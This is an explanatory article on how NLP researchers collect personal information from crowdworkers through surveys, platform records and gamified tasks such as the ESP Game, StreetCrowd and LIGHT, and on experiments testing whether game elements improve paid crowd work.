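# Gamification and personal surveys in crowdsourced data collection, and the privacy of workers

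## What do researchers collect from crowdworkers besides the task itself?

Crowdsourcing means splitting a large job into small pieces and offering them online to many people, usually for pay. Researchers use it to build machine-learning datasets because a program that learns from examples needs thousands that people have written, sorted or scored. On a crowdsourcing platform, requesters (researchers or companies) post tasks and workers choose which to do. Amazon Mechanical Turk, or MTurk, opened in late 2005 and became the best-known platform. Its *Participation Agreement* defines the terms "Workers" and "Requesters". Kauffman (2026) writes in *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here* that more than 500,000 workers had signed up at one time. Kauffman turned to MTurk in 2015, when an illness made it necessary to work from home, and relied on it as a full-time job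 that included surveys, data collection, AI training and content moderation.

Posting a task takes little effort. According to *The Dark Side of Recruitment in Crowdsourcing* (Xie, Maddalena and colleagues, 2023), the requester designs a web page, typically a form, and sets the payment and the number of workers. The platform then allocates the work, collects the answers and returns them, for a fee of 20 to 25 percent. Requesters can typically look up a worker's past performance and qualifications, while workers learn very little about who the requester is.

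Much of this work comes from natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computing that deals with human language. In *Beyond Fair Pay*, Shmueli, Fell and colleagues (2021) sort the tasks NLP researchers give crowdworkers into labelling, evaluation and production. In labelling, workers tag existing data, for instance by marking every person's name in a news article. In evaluation, they score something, often a machine's output, for instance by rating the fluency of an automatic summary from 1 to 5. In production, they write something new, such as a caption for a photograph.

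Labelling can be objective, such as deciding whether "Lagos" is a place name, or subjective, such as deciding whether a tweet is sarcastic or a comment hateful. The difference matters for privacy because subjective labels, unlike objective ones, may well depend on the worker's personality, cultural background, opinions or mood.

### One worker, one task

In a subjective labelling task on MTurk, roughly as the platform worked in 2020, a research group might want to know which of several thousand online comments are offensive. A worker fills in a page of personal questions, then marks a hundred comments as offensive or not. Besides the hundred labels, the group now has a good deal of information about the worker from the worker's own answers, the platform's records, and whatever can be inferred from the labels.

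The most common personal questions are about demographics, such as gender, age, country, ethnicity or education. Pérez-Rosas and Mihalcea (2015), for example, asked their workers for gender, age, country of origin and education level. A few researchers add a personality test, usually the Big Five, the standard questionnaire in academic psychology. It measures openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Workers rate how well short statements such as "I am the life of the party" (an extraversion item) describe them, often on a five-point scale, and the researcher adds up the ratings for each trait. Requesters can also write their own qualification tests to keep out careless workers, and they can ask almost anything in these tests.

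The platform can give researchers some information about workers before the task begins. MTurk let requesters restrict a task by built-in attributes, and those listed by Shmueli and colleagues include age, gender, education, employment, marital status, financial situation, physical fitness, purchasing habits, handedness and political affiliation. A requester who opened a task only to people of one political affiliation therefore knew the affiliation of everyone who completed it without asking a survey question.

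The requester also received the worker ID, a string of 14 letters and digits, with each finished task. Amazon tied this seemingly anonymous code to an account that held the worker's full name, email address and bank account number, and outsiders could sometimes trace it to a real person. Because the ID never changed, a requester could also use it to link all the tasks one worker had done for them, even months apart. A worker who used the platform's contact option to ask about an unclear instruction also gave the requester their email address.

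MTurk also recorded how long workers took, even on the dullest objective tasks. Researchers use these times, and have recently begun using them to help spot answers written by chatbots. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected free-text answers from crowdworkers, 44 had noticed answers that a chatbot had apparently written, and 28 of those 44 named unusually fast completion as a sign. About 39 percent of the 44 had rejected submissions on suspicion, so a timing record that the worker never thought about can affect whether the worker gets paid.

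Workers can reveal personal information through the task itself, without being asked for it. Shmueli and colleagues point out that judgements about hate speech can indicate political orientation. Labels for emotion might reveal a worker's personality or mood, and the questions that a worker writes for a question-answering dataset point to interests and cultural background. One label reveals almost nothing, but a hundred, compared with other workers' labels for the same comments, could show which groups a worker tends to think it acceptable to insult. A requester could also draw the wrong conclusion from these labels.

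Haber and colleagues (2023) hired 14 people through Upwork, a freelancing platform, to find attacks in 15,000 online comments, and also asked them to complete a short survey about themselves. The resulting description of the workers is thorough, and *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) reproduces it as an example of good reporting. Ten of the workers identify as women and four as men, eight are aged 18 to 29 and six 30 to 39, and nearly all are native or near-native speakers of Indonesian. One worker identified as Minang, one as Javanese and one as coming from Flores. Each of these last details describes a single person, so it could help identify them. At least one worker declined to give an ethnicity, apparently for this reason.

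The same project also shows why researchers want to know who is judging. Three workers read each comment, and all three agreed on only 49.4 percent of the comments, even though the team had trained them to follow detailed guidelines and set aside their own opinions.

Some tasks are gamified, which means they include game elements such as points, levels, rankings or a story without being games themselves. A game with a purpose is a complete game that produces useful data as people play it. If the research group had awarded points for each comment and published a ranking, it would also have held each worker's score and rank, and perhaps a record of how long they kept playing. Requesters do not always control the game elements. MTurk itself introduced a "Daily Goals Dashboard", where workers could set targets for the number of tasks they completed and the amount they earned.

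### How often researchers do this

In the best-known count, now dated, Shmueli and colleagues reviewed all 6,776 papers that three leading NLP conferences (ACL, EMNLP and NAACL) accepted from 2015 to 2020. They found 703 that used crowdworkers, with the yearly number rising from 59 to 180. Only 122 of these papers discussed payment, and only 14, or 2 percent, mentioned approval or exemption by an ethics board, the committee that reviews research on people (in the United States, an institutional review board or IRB).

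That last figure counts only mentions of review, and a team can go through a review without writing about it. Still, the lack of mentions was consistent with a common belief in the field at the time that paid labelling needed no review if the pay was fair. Shmueli and colleagues quote university teaching slides that told students this, and dispute the advice.

They also sorted the tasks by type and gave each type a rating for how likely it is to expose sensitive information about the worker:

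| Task type | Share of crowdsourced tasks, 2015–2020 | Risk of exposing workers' sensitive information |
|---|---|---|
| Objective labelling | 34% (with subjective labelling) | Low |
| Subjective labelling | counted in the row above | Medium |
| Evaluation | 43% | Medium |
| Production | 23% | High |

Shmueli and colleagues based the ratings on their own judgement and did not measure exposure in any dataset. The order is still plausible, since writing a story from a set of photographs probably reveals more about a person than tagging nouns does. If the ratings are right, at least 66 percent of the tasks carried a medium or high risk, because evaluation and production tasks alone make up that share.

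Personal surveys and games were uncommon in the six years the paper covers. It cites the demographic questions of Pérez-Rosas and Mihalcea and two papers with personality tests, by Yang and colleagues (2015) and by Ding and Pan (2016). It also cites a few papers that used games, including Niculae and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil (2016) and Urbanek and colleagues (2019). It gives no totals for surveys or games, so readers can't calculate percentages from it. Requesters probably got most of the personal information in those years from the platform and from the work itself.

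A newer count exists, though it measures something slightly different. Kunilovskaya and colleagues had a language model read 1,603 papers from the same family of conferences, published between 2018 and 2025, and extract 2,667 separate tasks in which people had labelled, judged or written data. Against a set of 41 papers that the researchers had coded by hand, the model agreed with the final coding about as often as two human coders agreed with each other (79.9 and 79.2 percent). The table compares the first four years with the last four:

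| What the paper reports | 2018–2021 | 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers did the task | 46.7% | 25.0% |
| Gender of the people who did it | 1.0% | 8.3% |
| Age | 0.8% | 7.3% |
| Country of residence | 11.9% | 14.7% |
| Country of origin | 0.5% | 2.9% |
| Political orientation | 0.1% | 0.7% |

Reports of gender rose steeply, from 8 tasks to 157, but are still low. The figures cover students and hired experts as well as crowdworkers, and include only what authors published, so a team that asked for age but did not publish the answers does not appear. Kunilovskaya and colleagues also picked papers whose titles or abstracts mention human annotation, which may make reporting look better than it is across the field. Their figure for education, which rose from 22.2 to 47.0 percent, is best left aside because they counted education as reported whenever a paper described its annotators as experts.

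Some of the pressure to report comes from conferences. Since 2022, authors have had to answer a checklist, now part of the submission form at ACL Rolling Review, which runs peer review for these conferences. It asks how they obtained consent, whether an ethics board approved or exempted the data collection, and whether they reported the basic demographic and geographic characteristics of their annotators. Authors may answer no if they give a reason. Kunilovskaya and colleagues found no sign that the checklist produced a large immediate improvement in reporting overall. Reporting was already improving before the checklist, and the trend flattened after 2022.

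Evidence on how often researchers report ethics review is patchy. *Use of Formal Ethical Reviews in NLP Literature*, a 2021 study, found almost no ethics approvals in NLP papers before 2006 and a steady increase from 2016. Outside NLP, *Human Participants in AI Research* (McKee, 2023) looked at two large AI conferences, AAAI and NeurIPS. About 9 percent of recent papers had collected original data from people, and fewer than one in four of those confirmed an independent ethics review. For hate speech, *Web(er) of Hate* (2025) reviewed the papers behind existing datasets and found 14 that stated an approval or exemption. Another 27 discussed ethical matters such as anonymisation without mentioning a review. These numbers are hard to compare because the fields and methods differ, but they suggest that reporting of ethics review has risen from almost nothing, though most papers still don't report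 it.

### From open marketplaces to vetted workers

Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk) hosted 80 percent of the tasks in the 2015–2020 count. Researchers can no longer post work there, because it stopped taking submissions on 30 September 2026. TechRepublic's *Amazon Mechanical Turk to Shut Down Sept. 30 After 21 Years* (2026) reports that new sign-ups ended in July and that Amazon gave no specific reason.

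Researchers had been recruiting from a wider range of platforms and groups for some time. Among the 100 experienced researchers surveyed by Velutharambath and colleagues, 53 percent had used Prolific, which recruits and vets a panel of people for research studies, and 47 percent had used MTurk. One respondent preferred a small in-house group whose answers the team could check at random. In a larger count by Kunilovskaya and colleagues, the share of tasks done by a named group outside the crowd, such as students, experts or hired assistants, rose from 32.2 to 53.1 percent, and the share that used people with specialised knowledge rose from 19.2 to 37.2 percent. The number of crowdsourced tasks also grew, from 358 to 476, but more slowly than the rest. Companies that build chatbots recruit through AI-training platforms such as Outlier, where people write and grade model answers, often in their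 professional field.

As crowdsourcing moves from open marketplaces to vetted panels, requesters and platforms learn more about workers. Anyone on an open marketplace could take a simple task with little more than an account, but a person who gets work as a chemist or a native speaker of Javanese first has to disclose a degree or a birthplace. Suspicion that workers are using chatbots also leads to more data collection. Prolific already lets researchers switch on authenticity checks for free-text questions. For studies that allow some AI help, Velutharambath and colleagues suggest tracking workers' web behaviour or logging their interactions to see how much of the answer came from a machine.

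## Why turn a data-collection task into a game?

Labelling is mostly dull, and a dataset needs a lot of it. Researchers usually pay people to do it, but *Challenges in Annotation* (Öhman, 2020) points out that junior researchers and PhD students often can't find the money. If the task is a game, people who enjoy it or want to move up a ranking may do it for nothing, or keep at it for longer than the pay would justify. *Sentimentator* (Öhman and Kajava, 2018) draws on game-design research, which holds that people stick with an activity when they feel connected to others, feel they are getting better at it and feel free to choose it. Rankings can help players feel connected, and points and levels can help them feel they are improving. It is harder to make players feel free if they are students who need the course credit, as the first players of Sentimentator were.

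Some researchers use a game because they want behaviour that a form would not produce. Two people who disagree while solving a puzzle together will have a real argument, with hesitation, jokes and bad spelling, whereas a worker asked to invent an argument will write what they think one looks like. Another reason is to avoid payment, which Niculae and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil (2016) thought could bias how players behaved. In *Conversational Markers of Constructive Discussions*, they chose puzzles that people would solve for fun.

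### The ESP Game

In 2003 Luis von Ahn and Laura Dabbish of Carnegie Mellon University wanted labels for the images on the web. Search engines inferred what an image showed from the text around it, so Google's first result for "car" could be a map of Chicago. *Labeling Images with a Computer Game* (von Ahn and Dabbish, 2004) describes their solution, a game with a purpose for two players who don't know each other.

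The server pairs people at random and shows both of them the same image. They can't communicate, but each types guesses, and when both have typed the same word they earn points and move to the next image. A game lasts two and a half minutes, and a pair that agrees on 15 images gets a large bonus. The instructions tell players to "think like each other" and never ask them to describe the image.

Von Ahn and Dabbish illustrate this with a picture of a bag. One player types "purse", then "bag", then "brown", while the other types "handbag", then "purse". Because both typed "purse", the game stores it as a label. The players share only the image, so a match is good evidence that the word relates to it. If both ignored the picture and typed five random words from a list of 1,000 common ones, they would match on some word about once in 40 images, and on any particular wrong word about once in 40,000.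 A researcher who wants more certainty can require several pairs to agree on a word independently, although von Ahn and Dabbish accepted a label after one match.

Real mistakes are less random than that. The published labels for a photograph of a dog are "dog", "leash", "German", "Shepard", "standing" and "canine". Two strangers apparently misspelled "shepherd" in the same way, and "German" makes little sense as a label without that word.

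Requiring players to agree also favours some good labels over others. "Handbag" and "brown" both fit the picture, but neither became a label in that round because only one player typed each. The safest guess is a word that a stranger would quickly think of, so the first label is often very general, such as "man" or "picture". Players shown photographs of a university's professors would probably type "man" or "woman", although the university's own students could have typed the names.

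Von Ahn and Dabbish used taboo words to address part of this problem. Once a pair has agreed on "purse", the next pair to see the image can't use "purse", its plural or any phrase that contains it, and might agree on "bag" instead. The pair after that can't use either word. The game displays up to six taboo words per image, and when pairs keep giving up on an image, the researchers remove it from the game for several months. Taboo words produce more varied and specific labels. They don't help with labels that require knowledge few people share, so von Ahn and Dabbish suggested separate "theme rooms", such as one for art lovers.

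In the first four months, 13,630 people played and produced 1,271,451 labels for 293,760 images. More than 80 percent came back on another day. A reporter for Science News who tried the game found it hard to stop and kept hoping to rise on the list of top players. Thirty-three people played more than 1,000 games each. An average pair produced 3.89 labels a minute, or nearly ten a game, so these 33 people helped produce roughly a quarter of all the labels, unless they often played with each other.

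Two small tests suggest that the labels were good. In one, 15 people typed their own words for 20 images, and their words included at least five of the game's six labels for every image. In the other, another 15 people judged six labels for each of 20 images and found, on average, 5.1 useful and 0.1 unrelated to the picture. All the test images came from the 1,023 that had more than five labels, which may have favoured images that are easy to describe.

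By September 2006 Google had taken up the ESP Game. Techdirt's *Google Takes On ESP Game, But Needs Some Marketing Help* (2006) noted that the game appeals to researchers because they get accurate labels for a large collection of photos without paying anyone.

### StreetCrowd

Unlike the ESP Game, whose players never talk to each other, StreetCrowd was built to collect conversations. Niculae and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil created it at Cornell University. A team of two or more people tries to work out where a set of Google Street View images comes from. Each player first explores alone for three minutes, marks a guess on a world map, gives a reason and states how confident they are. The team then enters a chatroom with a shared map and a single marker that anyone can move. The game ends when everyone agrees or time runs out. The score is the distance between the team's marker and the true location,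 and the main page shows a leaderboard of the best team players.

The researchers used the chats to study when a discussion is worth having. They called a discussion constructive if the team's final answer was better than the average of its members' first guesses:

constructiveness = team's score − average of the individual scores

The scores are negative distances in kilometres, so higher is better. If three players' initial answers are 1,000, 2,000 and 6,000 kilometres from the right place, their average error is 3,000 kilometres. A team answer that is 1,500 kilometres off counts as an improvement of 1,500 kilometres, even though one member did better alone.

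In the 1,450 games that the researchers kept, 32 percent of discussions did not improve on the average guess. The team beat its best member in 36 percent and did worse than its worst member in 17 percent. Teams that beat their best member tended to share the work more evenly, with nobody supplying most of the ideas. Their members also tended to use fewer hedging words, such as "would", when they introduced an idea.

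Niculae and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil then trained a program to predict from the conversation whether it would be constructive. It scored 0.60 with the whole chat and 0.57 with only the first 20 seconds, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, so the signal is probably real but weak.

By 2017 more than 5,800 people had played nearly 12,600 team games. A follow-up paper, *When Confidence and Competence Collide* (Fu, Lee and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, 2017), compared how good each player thought their first guess was with how good it actually was. Players had to rate their guess by clicking one of four buttons, from "Could be anywhere" to "I know the region!!!". More than half misjudged themselves. Confident players had more influence on the team's answer even when their own guesses were no better, and teams often did worse as a result. A player's language also predicted confidence better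 than competence. A questionnaire could have asked people how confident they were, but it would not have recorded how they influenced their teammates.

### LIGHT

LIGHT is closer to ordinary crowdsourcing. In *Learning to Speak and Act in a Fantasy Text Adventure Game*, Urbanek, Fan and colleagues (2019), most of them at Facebook AI Research, hired MTurk workers to write a fantasy world and then play characters in it. The aim was to train programs to hold a conversation and act in a setting presented as text.

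Workers built the world in stages. Some wrote locations, such as a graveyard with an unfinished mausoleum, and others listed the characters and objects in them. In further tasks, workers gave each character a short first-person persona and a few belongings, and each object a description and some properties, such as whether a character can eat or wear it. They produced 663 locations, 1,755 characters and 3,462 objects.

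Pairs of workers then played two characters in one location. On each turn a player wrote a line of dialogue and could also perform an action, such as "give crown to servant", or one of 22 emotes, such as a wink or a sigh. Actions changed the state of the world, so players could only hand over a crown they were holding. In one dialogue a king tells a servant to polish the royal scepter, and the servant puts it in a bucket. Workers produced 10,777 dialogues. The game elements Urbanek and colleagues describe are the roles, the setting and the rules about actions. They don't mention points or a leaderboard.

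The researchers expected workers to share a rough idea of what belongs in a fantasy world, which would make the dialogues consistent. The setting also made it easy to spot anyone who mentioned a real city or a modern gadget. Feedback from the early trials showed that mixing creative writing with mechanical corrections kept workers more engaged.

The researchers trained several kinds of model on 110,877 lines of this dialogue. Some picked the most suitable next line, action or emote from a list, and others wrote a reply word by word. The best dialogue model used the language model BERT and picked the true next line out of 20 candidates 76.5 percent of the time in locations like those it had trained on, compared with 87.5 percent for people. In new kinds of location, the model scored 70.5 percent and people scored 91.8. The game world itself seems to have helped, since in a separate comparison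 a model given only the earlier dialogue scored 68.1 percent, and one also given the setting, personas, objects and actions scored 76.0.

The dialogues then helped researchers collect more. In *How to Motivate Your Dragon* (2020), researchers gave LIGHT's characters quests and let people attempt them in conversation with a model trained on the original LIGHT data and on conversations from a public version of the game.

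### Games for course credit or pay

Game features can also be added to an ordinary labelling task. *Creating a Dataset for Multilingual Fine-grained Emotion-detection Using Gamification-based Annotation* (Öhman, Kajava and colleagues, 2018) describes Sentimentator, a platform designed for labelling lines from film subtitles with eight emotions, such as anger, joy and trust. It had leaderboards and a rank for each player. Players earned their rank by matching labels that experts had already given to some of the sentences, and later by matching high-ranked players. The rank therefore also served as a quality check, and the researchers could drop the labels of low-ranked players.

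The published formula multiplies the player's rank by an average penalty for disagreement:

confidence in a new label = player's rank × average of (1 − confidence in an earlier label × distance from it)

The distance runs from 0 for the same emotion at the same strength to 1 for intense opposites. If a player with a rank of 0.9 gives a label 0.2 away from a single expert label, which always has a confidence of 1, the player's label gets a confidence of 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. The player's rank is the average of these confidence values. Taken literally, this rule means that no new label can score higher than the player's current rank, so the rank can never rise, and a player who makes a mistake on their first sentence can't recover. An earlier version by Öhman and Kajava, in which rank is the share of available points that a player has won on expert-checked sentences, doesn't have this problem.

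The platform that students used was much simpler, and Öhman calls it "lightly gamified". Players could see a score reflecting how many sentences they had labelled, but leaderboards and player rankings were still future improvements. The work was a pass/fail assignment for a university course. Öhman asked for 1,000 sentences but let students stop after two hours, and they averaged about 500. Many found the task interesting, and one kept going for almost three hours out of curiosity, but others were bored, and one called it "mindnumbingly boring". As Öhman acknowledges, the students had to take part and there was no plain version for comparison, so the results are weak evidence about gamification in paid work.

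*MeetUp! A Corpus of Joint Activity Dialogues in a Visual Environment* (2019) describes a game that paid its players. Two MTurk workers move separately through a set of rooms, shown as photographs, and try to end up in the same one. Neither can see where the other is, so they have to describe their surroundings in a chat. The researchers collected 430 of these dialogues and paid $0.15 a minute for up to five minutes, plus $0.10 for success.

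The game ends only when both players declare that they have met. *Grounded Agreement Games* (2019) explains why this rule matters. If one player could end the game alone, the other would have little reason to check anything. Because both have to commit to the answer, they share responsibility for it and have a natural moment, just before deciding, to ask what the other means by, say, "kitchen".

Researchers still use games to collect speech and text. *Characterizing Language Use in a Collaborative Situated Game* (2025) sorts what players say to each other in a cooperative game into categories such as status reports ("I've placed my portal"), acknowledgements, rejections and expressions of emotion like frustration or laughter.

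### What players do for points

People who play for a score look for the easiest way to raise it. In the ESP Game, where two partners score by typing the same word for an image, a large group could agree to type "a" for every image, for instance by spreading the plan on a popular website. Von Ahn and Dabbish paired players at random and started games only every 30 seconds, so friends who logged in together would rarely be paired. If the average time to agreement suddenly dropped, they could replace human partners with recordings of earlier games, and the trick would fail.

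StreetCrowd players could cheat by looking up the correct answer, so the researchers blocked links in the chat and used accounts and cookies to stop people from repeating a puzzle. They also removed games in which someone left the window and the player or team then guessed within 10 kilometres of the target. A few players confessed in the chat, and their games were removed too.

ESP players earn points for the labels that researchers want, so any trick that raises the score directly spoils the data. In StreetCrowd, players earn points for finding a location, while the researchers want the conversation. Players have little reason to fake a discussion that they only need for finding the place. This design is probably better where it is possible, but the game still shapes what people say. People trying to win a geography game talk about road signs and vegetation, and their chats may not resemble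 a meeting at work.

Pay can have the same effects as points. LIGHT asked workers to list the characters present in a location, and some skimmed the description for nouns. They concluded from a phrase about "the remains of adventurers long dead" that adventurers were there. The researchers' automatic check may have encouraged this, because it accepted only entries that shared words with the text. In MeetUp, players who met after two minutes earned $0.40 each, and those who took five minutes earned $0.85 each. Slow play therefore paid more per game, though slightly less per minute, and could have made some dialogues longer than necessary.

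Rules that reward agreement are a particular problem for subjective labelling. Öhman told the students that there were no right or wrong answers and they should trust their gut feeling. The full scoring system from 2018 would have lowered their rank whenever their feeling differed from the experts'. A player who reads a line as sad when most people read it as angry may be careless or may have a different background, and the formula does not distinguish between them. *XED* (Öhman, Pàmies and colleagues, 2020) describes the finished dataset, which generally keeps a label only if at least two people chose it. This makes the training data cleaner but removes most of the evidence about how people differ.

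### What the researchers recorded about players

| Game | Players | What the researchers recorded |
|---|---|---|
| ESP Game | 13,630 people in four months, unpaid | Accounts, IP addresses, every guess and its timing |
| StreetCrowd | More than 5,800 people by 2017, unpaid | Accounts, guesses, stated confidence, map zoom, full team chats |
| LIGHT | MTurk workers | Entry-test results, partners' ratings, response times, dialogues |
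| Sentimentator | 108 students, 63 of them active | Student e-mail addresses and ID numbers (as logins), labels, written feedback |
| MeetUp | MTurk workers | Chat dialogues |

Von Ahn and Dabbish give no ages, genders or countries for the ESP Game's players, and neither do Niculae and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil for StreetCrowd's. This protects the players somewhat, but nobody can check whose idea of an obvious label ended up in the data.

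The games recorded a good deal about their players without a questionnaire. The ESP Game could replay a player's guesses, at the speed they were typed, as the "partner" of a later stranger. StreetCrowd's records show how often a person overrates their own judgement, which many people would hesitate to tell an employer. Cornell's ethics board approved StreetCrowd. Its designers describe the dataset as publicly available, but on the project's website Niculae and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil ask researchers to e-mail them for access, which gives them some control over who reads the chats.

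LIGHT's workers played invented characters, which gave them a kind of privacy that the other workers lacked. One persona, for a servant, reads "I have not seen my family in a long time". A worker who plays the servant can write about loneliness or poverty without disclosing anything about their own life, unless they choose to draw on it.

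## Do game elements improve paid crowd work, and can they harm the people who do it?

A requester who pays crowdworkers might add game elements to get more work, better work or happier workers for the same money. Several teams have tested this by giving some workers a game and others an ordinary form. Early results were very favourable, but later experiments with fairer comparisons mostly found small effects or none.

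### Quantity and retention

*Quality through Flow and Immersion* (Eickhoff, Harris and colleagues, 2012) tested a game for collecting relevance judgements, which record whether a web page fits a search topic and help researchers evaluate search engines. The ordinary task showed workers a page and a topic and paid 2 US cents per judgement. In the game, a keyword from the page, such as "Eiffel Tower", slid down the screen, and the player steered it into one of four buckets: the real topic, two random topics or "other". Players earned points for agreeing with other players, and the game sped up after every ten keywords. Workers got 2 cents for the first round of ten keywords. They could then play four more rounds unpaid, for points and a place on the leaderboard.

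Most of the 795 players, nearly all from MTurk and a similar platform called CrowdFlower, kept playing. They made 105,221 judgements, 83.7 percent of them unpaid.

| | Ordinary task | Game |
|---|---|---|
| Judgements collected per hour | 95.2 | 352.1 |
| Workers who came back | 23% | 79.5% |
| Judgements flagged as cheating | 13.5% | 2.3% |
| Same answer when an item reappeared | 61.3% | 69.8% |
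| Effective hourly pay | $1.80 | $0.18 |

Feyisetan, Simperl and colleagues (2015), in *Improving Paid Microtasks through Gamification and Adaptive Furtherance Incentives*, reported an even larger gap. Their game, Wordsmith, borrowed heavily from the ESP Game and added levels, badges and an hourly ranking of the top five players. CrowdFlower workers earned 2 cents for describing one image with two keywords, either in the game or on the platform's standard form. People who used the form labelled one image each, while players labelled 32 on average and some labelled all 200 in the set.

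This is weak evidence for the game, because the form stopped after one image while the game let people continue. Feyisetan and colleagues acknowledge that they can't meaningfully compare the two amounts of work.

Maddalena, Ibáñez and colleagues (2023) fixed this problem in *Qrowdsmith*. (Elena Simperl worked on both studies.) They recruited 800 people on Prolific to count things like cars and bicycles in street photos, and divided them among eight versions of the task. In every version, including two with no game elements, people could continue without pay after the required photos. In each plain version, 99 out of 100 people did at least one extra photo. People in the matching game versions did about 10 percent more unpaid photos in total, but the typical player did slightly fewer, so a few enthusiasts probably account for the difference.

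It isn't clear why people on a flat fee kept counting cars for no extra pay. Some may have liked the task, and others may not have realised they could leave. Much of the free work in the Wordsmith experiment may also have come from letting people continue, rather than from the game. This explanation fits the return rates in the 2012 study less well, because workers on the ordinary task could also come back, and for better pay.

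Maddalena and colleagues also tested what makes people stay when they are about to quit. In four of the game versions, workers who clicked "Leave" saw an offer of a reward for 11 more photos:

| Reward for 11 more photos | Saw the offer | Accepted | Finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| £0.50 bonus | 96 | 53 | 34 |
| Points | 95 | 48 | 17 |
| Special badge | 93 | 51 | 16 |
| Power to see another player's answers | 91 | 33 | 7 |

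Points and a badge attracted nearly as many people as a bonus payment did, but only about a third of those who accepted them finished the work, compared with almost two thirds of those who accepted the bonus. Maddalena and colleagues concluded that requesters may do better to spend money recruiting new workers than persuading existing ones to stay.

### Accuracy

Eickhoff and colleagues compared the judgements they collected with labels from NIST, the US standards agency, which evaluates search technology. Judgements from the ordinary task matched NIST's labels 73 percent of the time, compared with 65 percent for single judgements from the game. The game's accuracy fell from 72 percent in the first round to 54 percent in the fifth as the keywords fell faster. It reached 82 percent only when the researchers combined an average of 32 judgements for each pair of page and topic. Collecting that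 many was affordable because the game cost just $27.74, while they estimated that the same number of ordinary judgements would have cost $2,104. They didn't test whether combining 32 ordinary judgements would have been more accurate still.

Wordsmith's accuracy results differed between experiments. In the first, the overlap with labels already known from the ESP Game was 52.5 percent for players and 42.9 percent for people using the form. But roughly 70 players had labelled each image, compared with three form users, which may have raised the players' score. The second experiment used 2,200 images and asked each person to label 11, so fewer players saw each image. This time the form had the highest overlap, at 48.4 percent, against 41.2 to 47.1 percent for three versions of the game. Players still agreed with each other more often than form users did (about 10 percent against 6).

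In the Qrowdsmith experiment, work got less accurate after people accepted an offer to continue, and the drop was largest for the cash bonus. Maddalena and colleagues suggest that people who took the money were trying to finish quickly. They advise against such offers when accuracy is critical.

Other experiments also conflict. *Game On?* (Gamboa, Niayeshnia and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2022 study in which paid workers labelled more 3D models in a game than in a plain version, but less accurately, and the extra output shrank among those who repeated the task. In a 2016 study, a game for tracing the outlines of objects substantially reduced quality, apparently because workers concentrated on playing. In a 2024 study, workers who received immediate feedback as they rated image quality answered faster and liked the task better, with no change in accuracy.

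### Enjoyment, and whether it depends on the worker

In many of these studies, the game changed the task itself. Sorting falling keywords is a different job from reading a web page, so a difference in the results could come from the points or from the new job. Gamboa and colleagues kept the task the same with and without the game elements. Workers on the platform Microworkers looked at five street images and decided whether a marked box contained a car. The game version added experience points, badges, a progress bar, some choice over the training and the order of the work, and a chance to rate the task. Workers earned $0.10 per session and could do up to three sessions.

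The researchers ran the experiment twice, first with 89 valid participants to look for patterns and then with 470 to check them. They found no significant overall difference between the plain task and the game in either run. In the larger run, median enjoyment on a standard questionnaire was 5.71 for the plain task and 5.86 for the game. Both versions had a median of three sessions per worker and a median accuracy score of 0.89.

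The smaller run suggested that the game helped some groups, but none of these differences remained significant after statistical correction for the number of comparisons, and none reappeared in the larger run. In the smaller run, women seemed to enjoy the game more and to complete about one more session, and people with little labelling experience also seemed to enjoy it more. With so many groups and outcomes, a few differences will look significant by chance. In the larger run, women's estimated enjoyment was slightly lower in the game.

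The only significant result in the larger run was that women were less accurate in the game, by 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the smaller, earlier run, the estimate for women was about the same size in the opposite direction, but not significant. A requester who designed a game for women after the first run, or removed it for women after the second, would probably have been acting on noise.

The game in this study had little room to increase the amount of work, because the median worker already did the maximum of three sessions. Gamboa and colleagues also point out that the task was easy, and that a game might matter more in long or tedious work. In the larger run, 293 valid participants did the plain version and 177 did the game. The paper doesn't explain the gap, and if more people had abandoned the game, those who remained would be the ones who minded it least.

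### Player types and the need for a profile

One explanation for weak average effects is that people like different games. The HEXAD questionnaire is an attempt to measure this. It starts from the same three needs as Sentimentator (connection, competence and freedom) and scores each person on six types:

- Philanthropists want to help others and to have a purpose.
- Socialisers want contact with other people.
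- Free spirits want to explore and create.
- Achievers want to learn and improve.
- Players want rewards such as points and prizes.
- Disruptors want to change the system, for better or worse.

People rate statements about themselves, and each type gets a score from 4 to 28. A designer could then offer a leaderboard to someone who scores high as a player, and show a philanthropist a message about the value of the data.

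Gamboa, Bauer and colleagues (2022), in *Rather Multifaceted than Disruptors*, gave the questionnaire to 276 valid participants on Microworkers and 204 on MTurk. The philanthropist type had the highest median score on both platforms (26 on Microworkers and 24 on MTurk), and the disruptor type had the lowest (17 and 21). The other four types all had medians of 25 and 23.

The scores were so close together that the questionnaire hardly sorted workers into types. The researchers concluded that almost any game element could motivate a broad range of workers, which removes much of the reason to tailor them. The scores may be similar partly because people tend to agree with flattering statements, such as that they help others or enjoy learning. The scores also had no significant relation to how well workers did the accompanying image task. Workers' continent and how often they checked the platform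 explained between 5 and 11 percent of the differences in scores.

How the team collected the answers matters for privacy, because workers who came to mark cars in photographs also supplied a motivational profile, for a total of $0.50. The team attached the questionnaire to an image-labelling task because surveys on their own attract a particular group of workers. They also asked for gender, age, continent, education, employment and how often each worker checked the platform, and later put the data online. Eickhoff and colleagues had similarly asked some of their workers about age, gender, education and income to learn who prefers games. Those who preferred the game were younger on average (27 against 34), more often men and better paid.

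Tailoring games to individual workers creates an ongoing reason to collect such profiles, because a game can't adapt to someone without data about them. The 2026 experiment avoided this by using the earlier results to design one game for everyone.

Wordsmith adapted to players through their behaviour. When someone tried to leave, it chose between six offers: a badge, a higher place on the leaderboard, the next level, faster bonus points, a look at other players' labels, or 5 cents. It gave each offer a score:

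score = A × B × C

A is this offer's share of all the times an offer had made someone stay. B is the share of people who stayed when they saw this offer after exactly this many images. C is the share of this offer's successes that came from people who had done a similar number of images. The score is the product of the three, so if A is 0.29, B is 2/3 and C is 0.16, it is about 0.03. The game generally showed the offer with the highest score.

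With these targeted offers, 77 percent of players labelled at least one more image, compared with 27 percent when the game picked offers at random. The difference was partly due to money, since about two in five targeted offers were for cash, compared with one in seven random ones. Targeting didn't increase the total work per person, as players labelled an average of 30 images with targeted offers and 33 with random ones.

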